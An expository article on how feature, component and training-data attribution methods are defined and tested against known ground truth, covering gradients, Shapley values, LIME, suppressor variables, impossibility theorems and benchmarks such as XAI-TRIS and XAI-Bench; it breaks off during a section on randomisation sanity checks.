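# Testing attribution methods where the correct explanation is known

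## What attribution methods claim and how a claim can be checked

An attribution method scores each part of an input, a network or a training set for its contribution to one of a model's outputs. Developers use the scores to find out why a classifier went wrong, and a clinician might use them to check whether a diagnosis is based on the relevant part of a scan. US law requires creditors who turn down an applicant to state their principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one bank's proposal to pick those reasons by attribution scores. Researchers have published dozens of methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction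 was below 0.5 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation).

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four common attribution methods on a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For one sentence containing the word "eastwood", one method gave that word the highest score in the sentence, another put it mid-range, and two gave it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier treats certain names as a sign of a good film can't check this with such conflicting results. The scores alone don't show which method is right, because nobody knows how the classifier used the word. Researchers therefore build cases where they do know, for instance by adding to the training data a made-up word that determines the label.

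### Inputs, components and training data

The "eastwood" scores are an example of input attribution, which divides responsibility among the parts of one input, such as words, pixels or the fields of a form. When the input is an image, the scores can be drawn over it to make a saliency map. Component attribution scores internal parts of the network, such as single neurons or attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text). In the film example, it would give high scores to the heads that carried information about "eastwood" to the final prediction. Training-data attribution scores the examples the model learned from, and might give high scores to a few glowing reviews of Clint Eastwood's films.

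Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that much the same techniques serve all three fields. One can grey out a patch of an image, disturb a neuron, or delete a training example and retrain the model, then record how the output changes. The last of these takes far more computation because each example requires a full training run, so many training-data methods are designed to estimate its result without retraining.

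*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that in research on language, attributing an answer often means finding a source that supports it. This other meaning of "attribution" doesn't involve contribution, since a web page can support an answer without having been in the training data.

### The methods and their formulas

Here $f(x)$ is the score the model gives to the output being studied, such as "positive", and $x_i$ is the $i$-th part of the input. In a language model, $x_i$ is a token (a word or part of a word), which the network represents as a long vector of numbers.

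The simplest method is the gradient norm, the size of the slope of the output with respect to each token's vector:

$$S_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

A large value means that a tiny change to the token would change the output a lot. The norm reduces a vector to one non-negative number, either by summing the absolute values of its entries (L1) or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (L2).

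Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value that is actually there, which gives a signed score:

$$S_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Both formulas look at the slope in one place only. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to get around this. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, say a black image or a vector of zeros, and averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

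$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

Other methods need no slopes. Occlusion, or erasure when the input is text, takes one part away and records the drop:

$$S_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

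Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with part $i$ removed or replaced by something neutral. The method has a weakness when either of two words is enough for the verdict. Removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players, deal with this by averaging over every possible company a part might keep. With $N$ the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ the output when only the parts in $S$ are present,

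$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Equivalently, the credit for part $i$ is the average change it makes when the parts are added one at a time in random order. The two interchangeable words now get half the credit each. An exact calculation needs up to $2^n$ subsets, so software approximates it. The best-known approximations are called SHAP and come from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). *A Unified Approach* also proved that, within a class of additive methods, Shapley values are the only solution with certain properties. The proof does not specify what it means for a part to be absent, and Sarpong and Commey think this is often the most consequential choice.

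LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches off random subsets of the input, collects the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy of the input, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which parts of the input that copy keeps, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The fitted coefficients $w$ are the scores. Limiting the number of nonzero coefficients keeps the result readable.

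The formulas explain part of the disagreement over "eastwood". The gradient norm ranked the word first, but it has no sign, so the ranking means only that the output is sensitive to the word. Gradient times input and LIME ranked it last, which can mean that the word pushes strongly against the predicted label. The first and last rankings could therefore both be correct. Integrated gradients gave the word a mid-range score, which is harder to reconcile with the other results.

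Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ shares out the relevance $R_j$ it has received among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The total score stays the same at each step, so the input scores again sum to the output. Practitioners use several variants of the rule, often different ones for different layers. On a plain network of rectified linear units without bias terms, one common variant reduces to gradient times input.

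Finally, there are attention weights, which cost nothing because a transformer (the architecture of BERT and of nearly all current language models) computes them anyway. An attention head at position $i$ takes in information from each position $j$ with weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$ and $k$ are vectors of length $d$ that the head derives from the tokens. It is tempting to treat a large weight as importance. Sarpong and Commey relay the main objection, which is that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction. There is also a mixing problem, described in the course notes of Bau Lab's *Week 7*: after a few layers the vector at one position contains information from many tokens, so a weight on that position no longer refers to a single word.

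### The same methods on functions anyone can read

Suppose $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is the price of an order with ten units of one product at 1 euro each and two units of another at 3 euros each, 16 euros in all. The gradient is $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 3)$, the unit prices, and ranks the second product first. Gradient times input is $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2) = (10, 6)$, the cost of each line, and ranks the first product first. Because the gradient is constant, integrated gradients equals $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'$ is the baseline. With a baseline of zero, this is again $(10, 6)$. If the baseline is last week's order of eight units of the first product and none of the second, it is $(2, 6)$, the breakdown of the 8-euro increase, and ranks the second product first.

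These answers differ because they address different questions about the same bill, not because any of them contains an error or the model has hidden parts. The methods' answers differ more on nonlinear functions. The table uses a baseline of zero throughout, and ReLU(t) is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Function and input | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Erasure | Shapley |
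|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 3x₂ at (10, 2) | (1, 3) | (10, 6) | (10, 6) | (10, 6) | (10, 6) |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |

The second row is Sundararajan and colleagues' example against plain gradients. The function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its slope at $x = 2$ is zero, even though $x$ is the only input that could have produced the output. This is called saturation, and I would count it as a failure of the gradient if the goal is to find where the output came from.

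The last row is less clear-cut. Integrated gradients credits only $x_1$, the smaller value, which limits the output, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is only one prediction but an unknown score for each feature, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Axioms such as completeness rule out some of these sets, but they don't guarantee that the remaining ones are useful.

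### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two, and a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained for the LIME paper shows why. It labeled newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism, and got 94% of unseen messages right. For one message, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words behind the prediction. These are absurd reasons for calling a text atheist, but they probably describe the classifier accurately, since "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. An explanation that highlighted "God" and "church" would have been far more plausible, but it would have hidden the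 classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

A strong correlation in the training data makes it likely that the classifier used the word on this message, but doesn't prove it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether people work better with explanations does not test this match either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, though the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning. Some researchers check whether a saliency map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object, which can penalise a faithful explanation. A network may recognise a cabbage butterfly partly by the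 leaf it sits on, and a faithful map would then score lower for including the leaf.

The danger is greater when the explanation is itself fluent text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that developers train large language models in ways that favour explanations that sound right over faithful ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Because an explanation simplifies the model, a determined search will always find an input where it fails, so they would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task. Degrees of faithfulness still have to be measured, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of three established measures can rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three. They attribute this to the phrase "accurately reflects the model", which doesn't specify which comparisons to run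 or what counts as a good result.

### Ablation, and why it does not settle the matter

Ablation means removing or replacing part of an input or a network to see how the output changes. For example, one could mask "eastwood" in the film classifier's input and see whether its prediction changes, or set an attention head's output to zero to test that component. Ablation provides the most direct evidence available about an ordinary model, and researchers often use it to evaluate attributions. Deletion tests, for instance, remove the highest-ranked inputs and record the effect.

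When removing a word from a sentence lowers the network's output, the word may have mattered, or the damaged sentence may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an empirical test that separates errors caused by altering the data from errors in the model or in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful if they predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance and the interventions are of a kind the model saw in training. By this standard, masking words is a fair test if the model saw masked words in training, and a doubtful one otherwise.

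An easier check is to run several methods and see whether they agree, but recent evidence suggests that methods can agree and still be wrong about a feature's effect. The Bau Lab notes recommend this check and say that high agreement should increase confidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) later compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into more interpretable pieces. The methods agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but they agreed poorly with the measured effects of ablating the features or turning them up. Several of these methods rely on the same gradients, so they can share the same mistakes.

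### Scoring a ranking against a known answer

When researchers fix the correct answer (the ground truth) in advance, they can score an attribution method by counting. Suppose they write an eight-token sentence in which exactly two tokens determine the label. A method ranks all eight tokens and places the two relevant ones 1st and 6th.

Suppose a method scores eight tokens, and the two that belong to the ground truth (the relevant ones) rank 1st and 6th. Precision@k is the share of the k highest-scored items that are relevant. Here precision@2 is 0.5, while random ordering would average 0.25. Rank depth is how far down the list one must read to find every relevant item, here 6. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item scores above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. The 1st-ranked token scores above all six irrelevant tokens and the 6th-ranked token scores above two, so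 AUROC is 8 of 12 pairs, or 0.67, against 0.5 for chance.

Other placements of the two tokens show how much each number leaves out.

| Ranks of the two relevant tokens | Precision@2 | Depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.0 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Average over random orderings | 0.25 | 6 | 0.50 |

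Precision@2 ignores everything below second place, so a relevant token ranked 3rd counts the same as one ranked 6th. Depth depends only on the lowest-ranked relevant token, so it doesn't reflect success at the top of the ranking. In this example depth also equals the random average exactly, so the same ranking looks twice as good as chance by precision@2 and no better than chance by depth. AUROC can be the same 0.67 for a method that ranks one relevant token first and for a method that ranks neither in the top two. On long texts, it can also be high when a relevant token is ranked too low for most people to read that far. A single relevant token ranked 50th out of 500 gets an AUROC of 0.90.

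Methods with similar precision can differ in depth. In one setting, Bastings and colleagues found that two ways of summarising a gradient had nearly equal precision, 0.56 and 0.60, but average depths of 13 and 21. The second repeatedly found one of the two planted tokens but missed the other.

A success rate means little without the chance level, which depends on the set-up. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can identify the one decisive example among ten in a prompt. A random guess succeeds 10% of the time if only the top-ranked example counts and 20% if the top two do. A good score on a single input can also be luck, so only an average over many inputs can show that a method does better than chance. In the eight-token sentence, 9 of the 28 possible placements of the relevant tokens give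 an AUROC of 0.67 or more, so a random ranking does at least that well about a third of the time.

An average can hide a large difference between two results. In the sparse-autoencoder study, the researchers also used pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. Attribution achieved an AUROC of 0.792 at locating sentiment they had inserted, but only 0.520 for sentiment they had deleted, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A pooled score would have looked like moderate success at both.

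All three measures use only the order of the scores, which depends on whether they are sorted by signed value or by absolute size. A word that counts strongly against the prediction ranks at the bottom by signed value but near the top by absolute size. Bastings and colleagues flipped some methods' rankings so that positive scores always meant support for the prediction. If they had sorted by absolute size, the two methods that ranked "eastwood" last might have ranked it close to first.

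## Deciding what the correct attribution is

Precision@k and AUROC require a list of the inputs that should get high scores. Even a designer who controls every detail of the data has to choose the criterion for putting an input on it.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease whose frequency is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects each reading for the patient's age. Suppose the records also contain family history, which is uninformative here and which the model ignores. If the correct attribution should contain the inputs that carry information about the label, it contains only blood pressure. If it should contain the inputs that the model's output depends on, it contains blood pressure and age. If it should contain the inputs a person would cite, a doctor who believes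 that the disease runs in families might name blood pressure and family history. A method that gives age a high score is therefore correct only by the second standard.

Scoring an attribution against the evidence people cite measures its plausibility. This can be useful when people know the solution, as when strong chess players mark the pieces that make a move correct. Otherwise, a faithful explanation can get a low score, as in the example of the butterfly and its leaf.

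*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the other two standards depends on the application. It compares two kinds of Shapley value that differ in how they fill in absent features. Interventional values draw the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones, while observational values draw them from what typically accompanies the known ones. For example, the model $f(x) = x_2$ ignores $x_1$. If both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, then at the input (1, 1) the interventional values are (0, 1) and the observational values are (¼, ¾). In the observational case, learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.5, and $x_1$ gets half of that rise because it comes first in half of the feature orderings.

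Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in a model of five-year mortality they trained on health-survey data without body mass index. The observational values for body mass index were still nonzero. This could help expose a model that relies on an excluded sensitive attribute through its correlates, even though it looks like a mistake.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compares interventional and observational feature rankings on two tasks. The first used a model of loan defaults. Resetting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average lowered the predicted risk far more when the rankings were interventional, which suits a rejected applicant who needs to know about the bank's model. The second used a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and a sparse model, which tends to keep a single gene from a correlated group. Observational rankings recovered more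 of the 40, which suits a biologist, who has little interest in which of several correlated genes one particular model happened to keep.

An answer planted in the training data may not be the correct explanation of the trained model. *OpenXAI* (2022) notes that nothing guarantees that a trained model will follow the planted rule. If the model relies on other features, a correct explanation of it will score badly. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows such a case, a small neural network whose decision regions disagree with the importance scores built into its training data.

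Benchmarks for graph networks, which classify the nodes in a graph of linked items, have a similar problem. A common planted answer is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction nearly as reliably as the whole house. A method that highlights only the square could therefore explain the model correctly and still get a lower score. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that picking nodes or edges at random is enough to recover some planted explanations.

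*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes one remedy for image data, which is to alter the parts of each image and take the ground truth from the changes in the model's predictions. The ground truth then depends on the model, but it is also a form of ablation, so the doubts about ablation apply to it unless the model saw similarly altered images in training.

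### An input that helps without being informative

Two microphones make the blood-pressure case exact. The first records a signal $z$, which is either 1 or −1, plus a background hum $d$. The second records only the hum. Signal and hum are independent, and the task is to recover the signal:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = z$$

A linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ outputs $w_1z + (w_1 + w_2)d$. This equals $z$ for every value of the hum $d$ only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, so the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which makes no errors. Its two weights have equal magnitude, even though $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $y$. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

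Suppose $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, so the inputs are (4, 3) and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1). Gradient times input gives (4, −3), as do integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero. A deletion test confirms that $x_2$ matters, since setting it to zero changes the output from the correct 1 to 4.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out a more general case, where the two inputs contain correlated but not identical noise. If the correlation is $c$ and the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best weights satisfy $w_2/w_1 = -c\,s_1/s_2$, so the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative input's in magnitude. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor.

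Observational Shapley values might seem likely to avoid this, since they take account of the data. They don't. In the microphone example, $x_2$ alone leaves the expected output at zero, but adding it to $x_1$ turns a guess about $z$ into certainty, so it receives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z - \mathbb{E}[z \mid x_1]\big)$$

The linear activation pattern does give $x_2$ a score of zero. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which is $z$. The score of $x_2$ is therefore the covariance of hum and signal, which is 0, and the score of $x_1$ is 1. The other methods that Wilming and colleagues found to give suppressors zero also use statistics of the training data, which can't be computed from the model alone.

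Haufe and colleagues count credit given to $x_2$ as a false positive. They propose that a method should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. Otherwise, they argue, people may draw the wrong conclusions from the scores. A doctor who sees age highlighted may distrust a sound model, and a scientist may pursue a variable unrelated to the disease. In a hiring model, weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model is exploiting the attribute or subtracting its influence from another input.

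The opposing view, which *OpenXAI* states most directly, is that an explanation of a trained model should describe the model's behaviour, not the data. The function $x_1 - x_2$ depends on $x_2$ as much as on $x_1$. If the second microphone breaks and records silence, the predictions will be wrong by the full amount of the hum, and an engineer who had seen the scores (1, 0) would have no reason to check that microphone.

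Much of this disagreement is about what it means to change $x_2$. A louder hum in the room enters both recordings and cancels, so the output stays the same. Editing the second recording alone shifts the output one for one. Haufe and colleagues mean a change in the room when they say that the model is invariant to changes in $x_2$, while their opponents mean an edit to the recording. Both statements are true, but one number per input can't represent both. I would want $x_2$ reported when looking for a fault in the model, but not when learning about the signal.

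### OR, AND and how to share credit

A designer who has chosen the model as the standard must still decide how much credit each input deserves. For example, one model might compute OR of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and another might compute AND. Both models output 1 at the input (1, 1), and the designer has to explain that output for each model.

The OR model is the earlier case where either of two words is enough. Leave-one-out, another name for erasure, scores both inputs 0, while Shapley values with a zero baseline give each ½. The output of AND falls to 0 when either input is set to 0, so leave-one-out scores both inputs 1. The Shapley values for AND are again ½, because the output rises to 1 only when the second input is added, and each input comes second in half of the orderings.

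| Model at (1, 1) | Leave-one-out | Shapley, zero baseline | Shapley, random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (⅛, ⅛) |
| AND | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (⅜, ⅜) |

As with the order bill, all of these numbers are correct. Leave-one-out measures whether the output changes when one input is removed, and it gives both inputs of OR a zero because neither is necessary. Shapley values divide the output's difference from the baseline among the inputs, and the two shares are equal by symmetry. If a benchmark lists both inputs as ground truth for OR, leave-one-out will fail even though it correctly measures whether each input is necessary.

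With a zero baseline, Shapley values can't distinguish AND, which requires both inputs, from OR, which requires only one. The last column uses a baseline in which each absent input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Before either input is known, OR's average output is then ¾ and AND's is ¼, which leaves ¼ to divide between the inputs for OR and ¾ for AND. The Shapley values now differ between the models, but only because the new baseline changes the question again.

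### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built an image benchmark on the principle that only inputs associated with the label deserve credit. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris. There are four tasks, one linear and three non-linear:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
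- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it.
- In the moving task, the T or L can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both added or both subtracted) or opposite signs.

The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or greyscale photographs. Smoothing makes pixels beside a shape share noise with the pixels under it. The pixels beside the shape then become suppressors, because a classifier can use them to remove noise from the pixels under it.

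Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination and trained up to three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They tested 16 attribution methods on images that the classifiers had labeled correctly. For comparison, they included four maps that don't use the classifier: the outputs of two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

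One measure is the share of a map's total score that falls on the ground-truth pixels. It does not penalize a map for leaving out part of a shape, because a classifier may not need the whole shape. In the XOR task, the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before their edges are blurred, so a map that spread its score evenly would get about 0.13. For the smaller moving shape, which covers 64 pixels, the figure would be about 0.02. Blurring the edges raises both figures somewhat.

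No method was best overall, and smoothing the background lowered the scores in most cases. In the moving task with smoothed noise, the fully connected network labeled 99.5% of test images correctly and the convolutional network 100%, yet an edge detector called the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods. It did so again in the XOR task with smoothed noise. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to ignore suppressors, did well in the linear task and best in the XOR task, but worse when the shape moved. Two networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps.

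A method may score lower than an edge detector because it misdescribes the classifier, or because it correctly shows that the classifier uses background pixels to cancel noise. *XAI-TRIS* cannot separate the two cases, since its ground truth comes from how the images were made. Networks with hand-set weights avoid this ambiguity. The edge detector's success also shows that a method can score well on these tasks without describing a classifier, since an edge detector contains no information about one.

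The XOR task is also a problem for the association principle. Each shape is added and subtracted equally often in both classes, so no single pixel predicts the class. Like the hum, a pixel is informative only in combination with others. Clark and colleagues therefore also accept inputs that are associated with the label "by construction". That is reasonable, but it means that the difference between a tetromino and a hum lies in how the data were generated, and this information is available to the designer but not to a method that has access only to the model. Wilming and colleagues leave a definition of importance for interacting features to future work.

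### Exact Shapley values as the answer key

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, chose a different ground truth for their library, XAI-Bench. They generate the features from known distributions, train a model and compute its Shapley values, by default the observational kind. On real data this requires guessing how absent features depend on known ones, for every subset of features. With normally distributed features a standard formula gives the answer. If the known features have the values $x_K$, the absent ones have the mean

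$$\mu_A + \Sigma_{AK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}(x_K - \mu_K)$$

where $\mu$ holds the means and $\Sigma$ the covariances.

The table shows results for a neural network trained on non-linear data in which every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. The first column is the correlation between a method's scores and the exact Shapley values. The second is the correlation between the scores and the change in output when a feature is replaced by the value predicted from the other features. The third, monotonicity, compares the effects of adding features one at a time in order of their scores. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates the dependence between features, and breakDown picks features greedily by their effect on the output.

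| Method | Exact Shapley | One feature replaced | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 |

BreakDown is worst by the first measure and best by the third, although the third hardly separates any method from random scores. SHAPR leads in the first column, as expected, because it estimates the Shapley values that serve as the answer key. XAI-Bench is therefore a good test of whether software approximates Shapley values accurately, but not of whether they were the right thing to compute. Leave-one-out would fail here on an OR model, as it would elsewhere.

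Liu and colleagues also varied the correlation between features. When the labels followed a linear rule and the features were independent, most methods scored above 0.9 on the measure that replaces one feature. Scores generally fell as the correlation rose, and LIME's fell by as much as 90% at a correlation of 0.99. Some of this fall probably comes from the measure itself. When features are nearly identical, the others predict a missing one almost perfectly, so replacing it barely changes the output even if the model gives it a large weight. LIME alters features independently, so its attributions still reflect that weight.

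To get closer to real data, Liu and colleagues imitated a wine-quality dataset with 11 features by copying its covariances. The methods ranked in the same order on the Shapley measure, with SHAPR at 0.945, SHAP at 0.825 and LIME at 0.745. Liu and colleagues accept that such data almost certainly differ from real data.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

OR and AND can receive identical Shapley values even though they react differently to the loss of an input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that every method that is both complete and linear can likewise give the same scores to models that react differently to changes in an input. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature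 gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a little from its present value. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, say rising and falling, and chooses between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the probability of correctly switching to the second, each taken for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. For any decision rule,

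$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip that ignores the attribution already achieves equality.

An example with one feature shows why. Let $x$ be a credit score, rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's score is 1. Model A outputs $x$. Model B's output rises with slope 2 until it reaches 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls with slope 2. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so completeness requires both attributions to be 1. Yet a slightly higher credit score would raise A's output and lower B's. The general proof also reshapes the model far from the input until the attributions match.

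The result needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around its present value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models includes functions that behave as specified nearby and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. The proof is for continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values. The result therefore does not cover inputs that are only present or absent, as in the OR example.

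Training may never produce a worst-case model like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied other cases. They show that, for functions $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$ and under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the functions. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and obtained the true answers by rerunning each network with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. The image test is severe because it treats single pixels as features, whereas people usually read a saliency map by region.

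Attribution methods can still give correct answers in some cases despite the theorems. The plain gradient answers the question perfectly for a sufficiently small neighbourhood; in the example, it is 1 for model A and −2 for model B. If the model is known to be linear, most methods work. The attribution of 1 also correctly describes how far the output is from the baseline, although the applicant wanted to know something else.

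Direct querying works too. To find out whether an output reacts to a feature, a user can try $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ and see whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, this raises no false alarms and detects a real reaction with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

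With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give 92%. The number of queries rises exponentially when features have to be varied together, and ten pixels require about 20,000.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later proved a different limit, which applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also showed that attribution to groups of features can succeed where attribution to single features cannot.

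### What to write down before testing

Haufe and colleagues recommend starting from what the user needs to know, turning that into a formal problem, and only then choosing or designing a method. For a benchmark that tests, for example, whether attribution methods can reveal that a hiring model penalises women, this means fixing several choices before anyone sees a score.

- The designer has to state the question. "Would the output change if only the recorded sex changed?" is about the model, and "Is sex related to job performance in these data?" is about the world. A model that uses sex as a suppressor gets a yes to the first and possibly a no to the second.
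- A removed entry needs a replacement, which could be a blank, a random value or a value that fits the rest of the application. The last option lets a first name stand in for the missing entry.
- The credit rule has to cover duplicates. If the form records sex in two places and either is enough to trigger the penalty, leave-one-out would make the model look fair.
- The unit of attribution (a field, a word or a group of fields) determines how long the list is and so what score chance would produce. The designer should also say whether the sign of a score counts and whether a method loses marks for omitting a relevant input.
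- The trained model has to pass a check that it learned the intended rule. High accuracy isn't enough if another rule gives the same labels. Changing the recorded sex on applications held back from training is more direct, and the designer should decide in advance how small an effect disqualifies the model.
- The comparison should include scores produced without the model, such as random numbers or each field's correlation with the label. If these do as well as the attribution methods, the test can't show that any method has described the model.

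## Randomisation tests: does the explanation depend on the model?

An edge detector beat nearly every attribution method on some of the tetromino tasks, although it uses no information about the classifier. An attribution method could also be mostly detecting edges on a real network, where there is no known correct explanation to check it against. Randomisation tests check for this by changing the model and recording whether the explanation changes too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two standard versions, which later work usually calls sanity checks.

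### Randomising the weights or the labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and the saliency maps a method produces for some images. The tester replaces learned weights with random numbers, computes the maps again for the same images, and measures how similar they are to the originals. Adebayo and colleagues did this in three ways:

- They randomised all the weights at once.
- They randomised the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on until the whole network was random. For Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages.
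- They randomised a single layer and left the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

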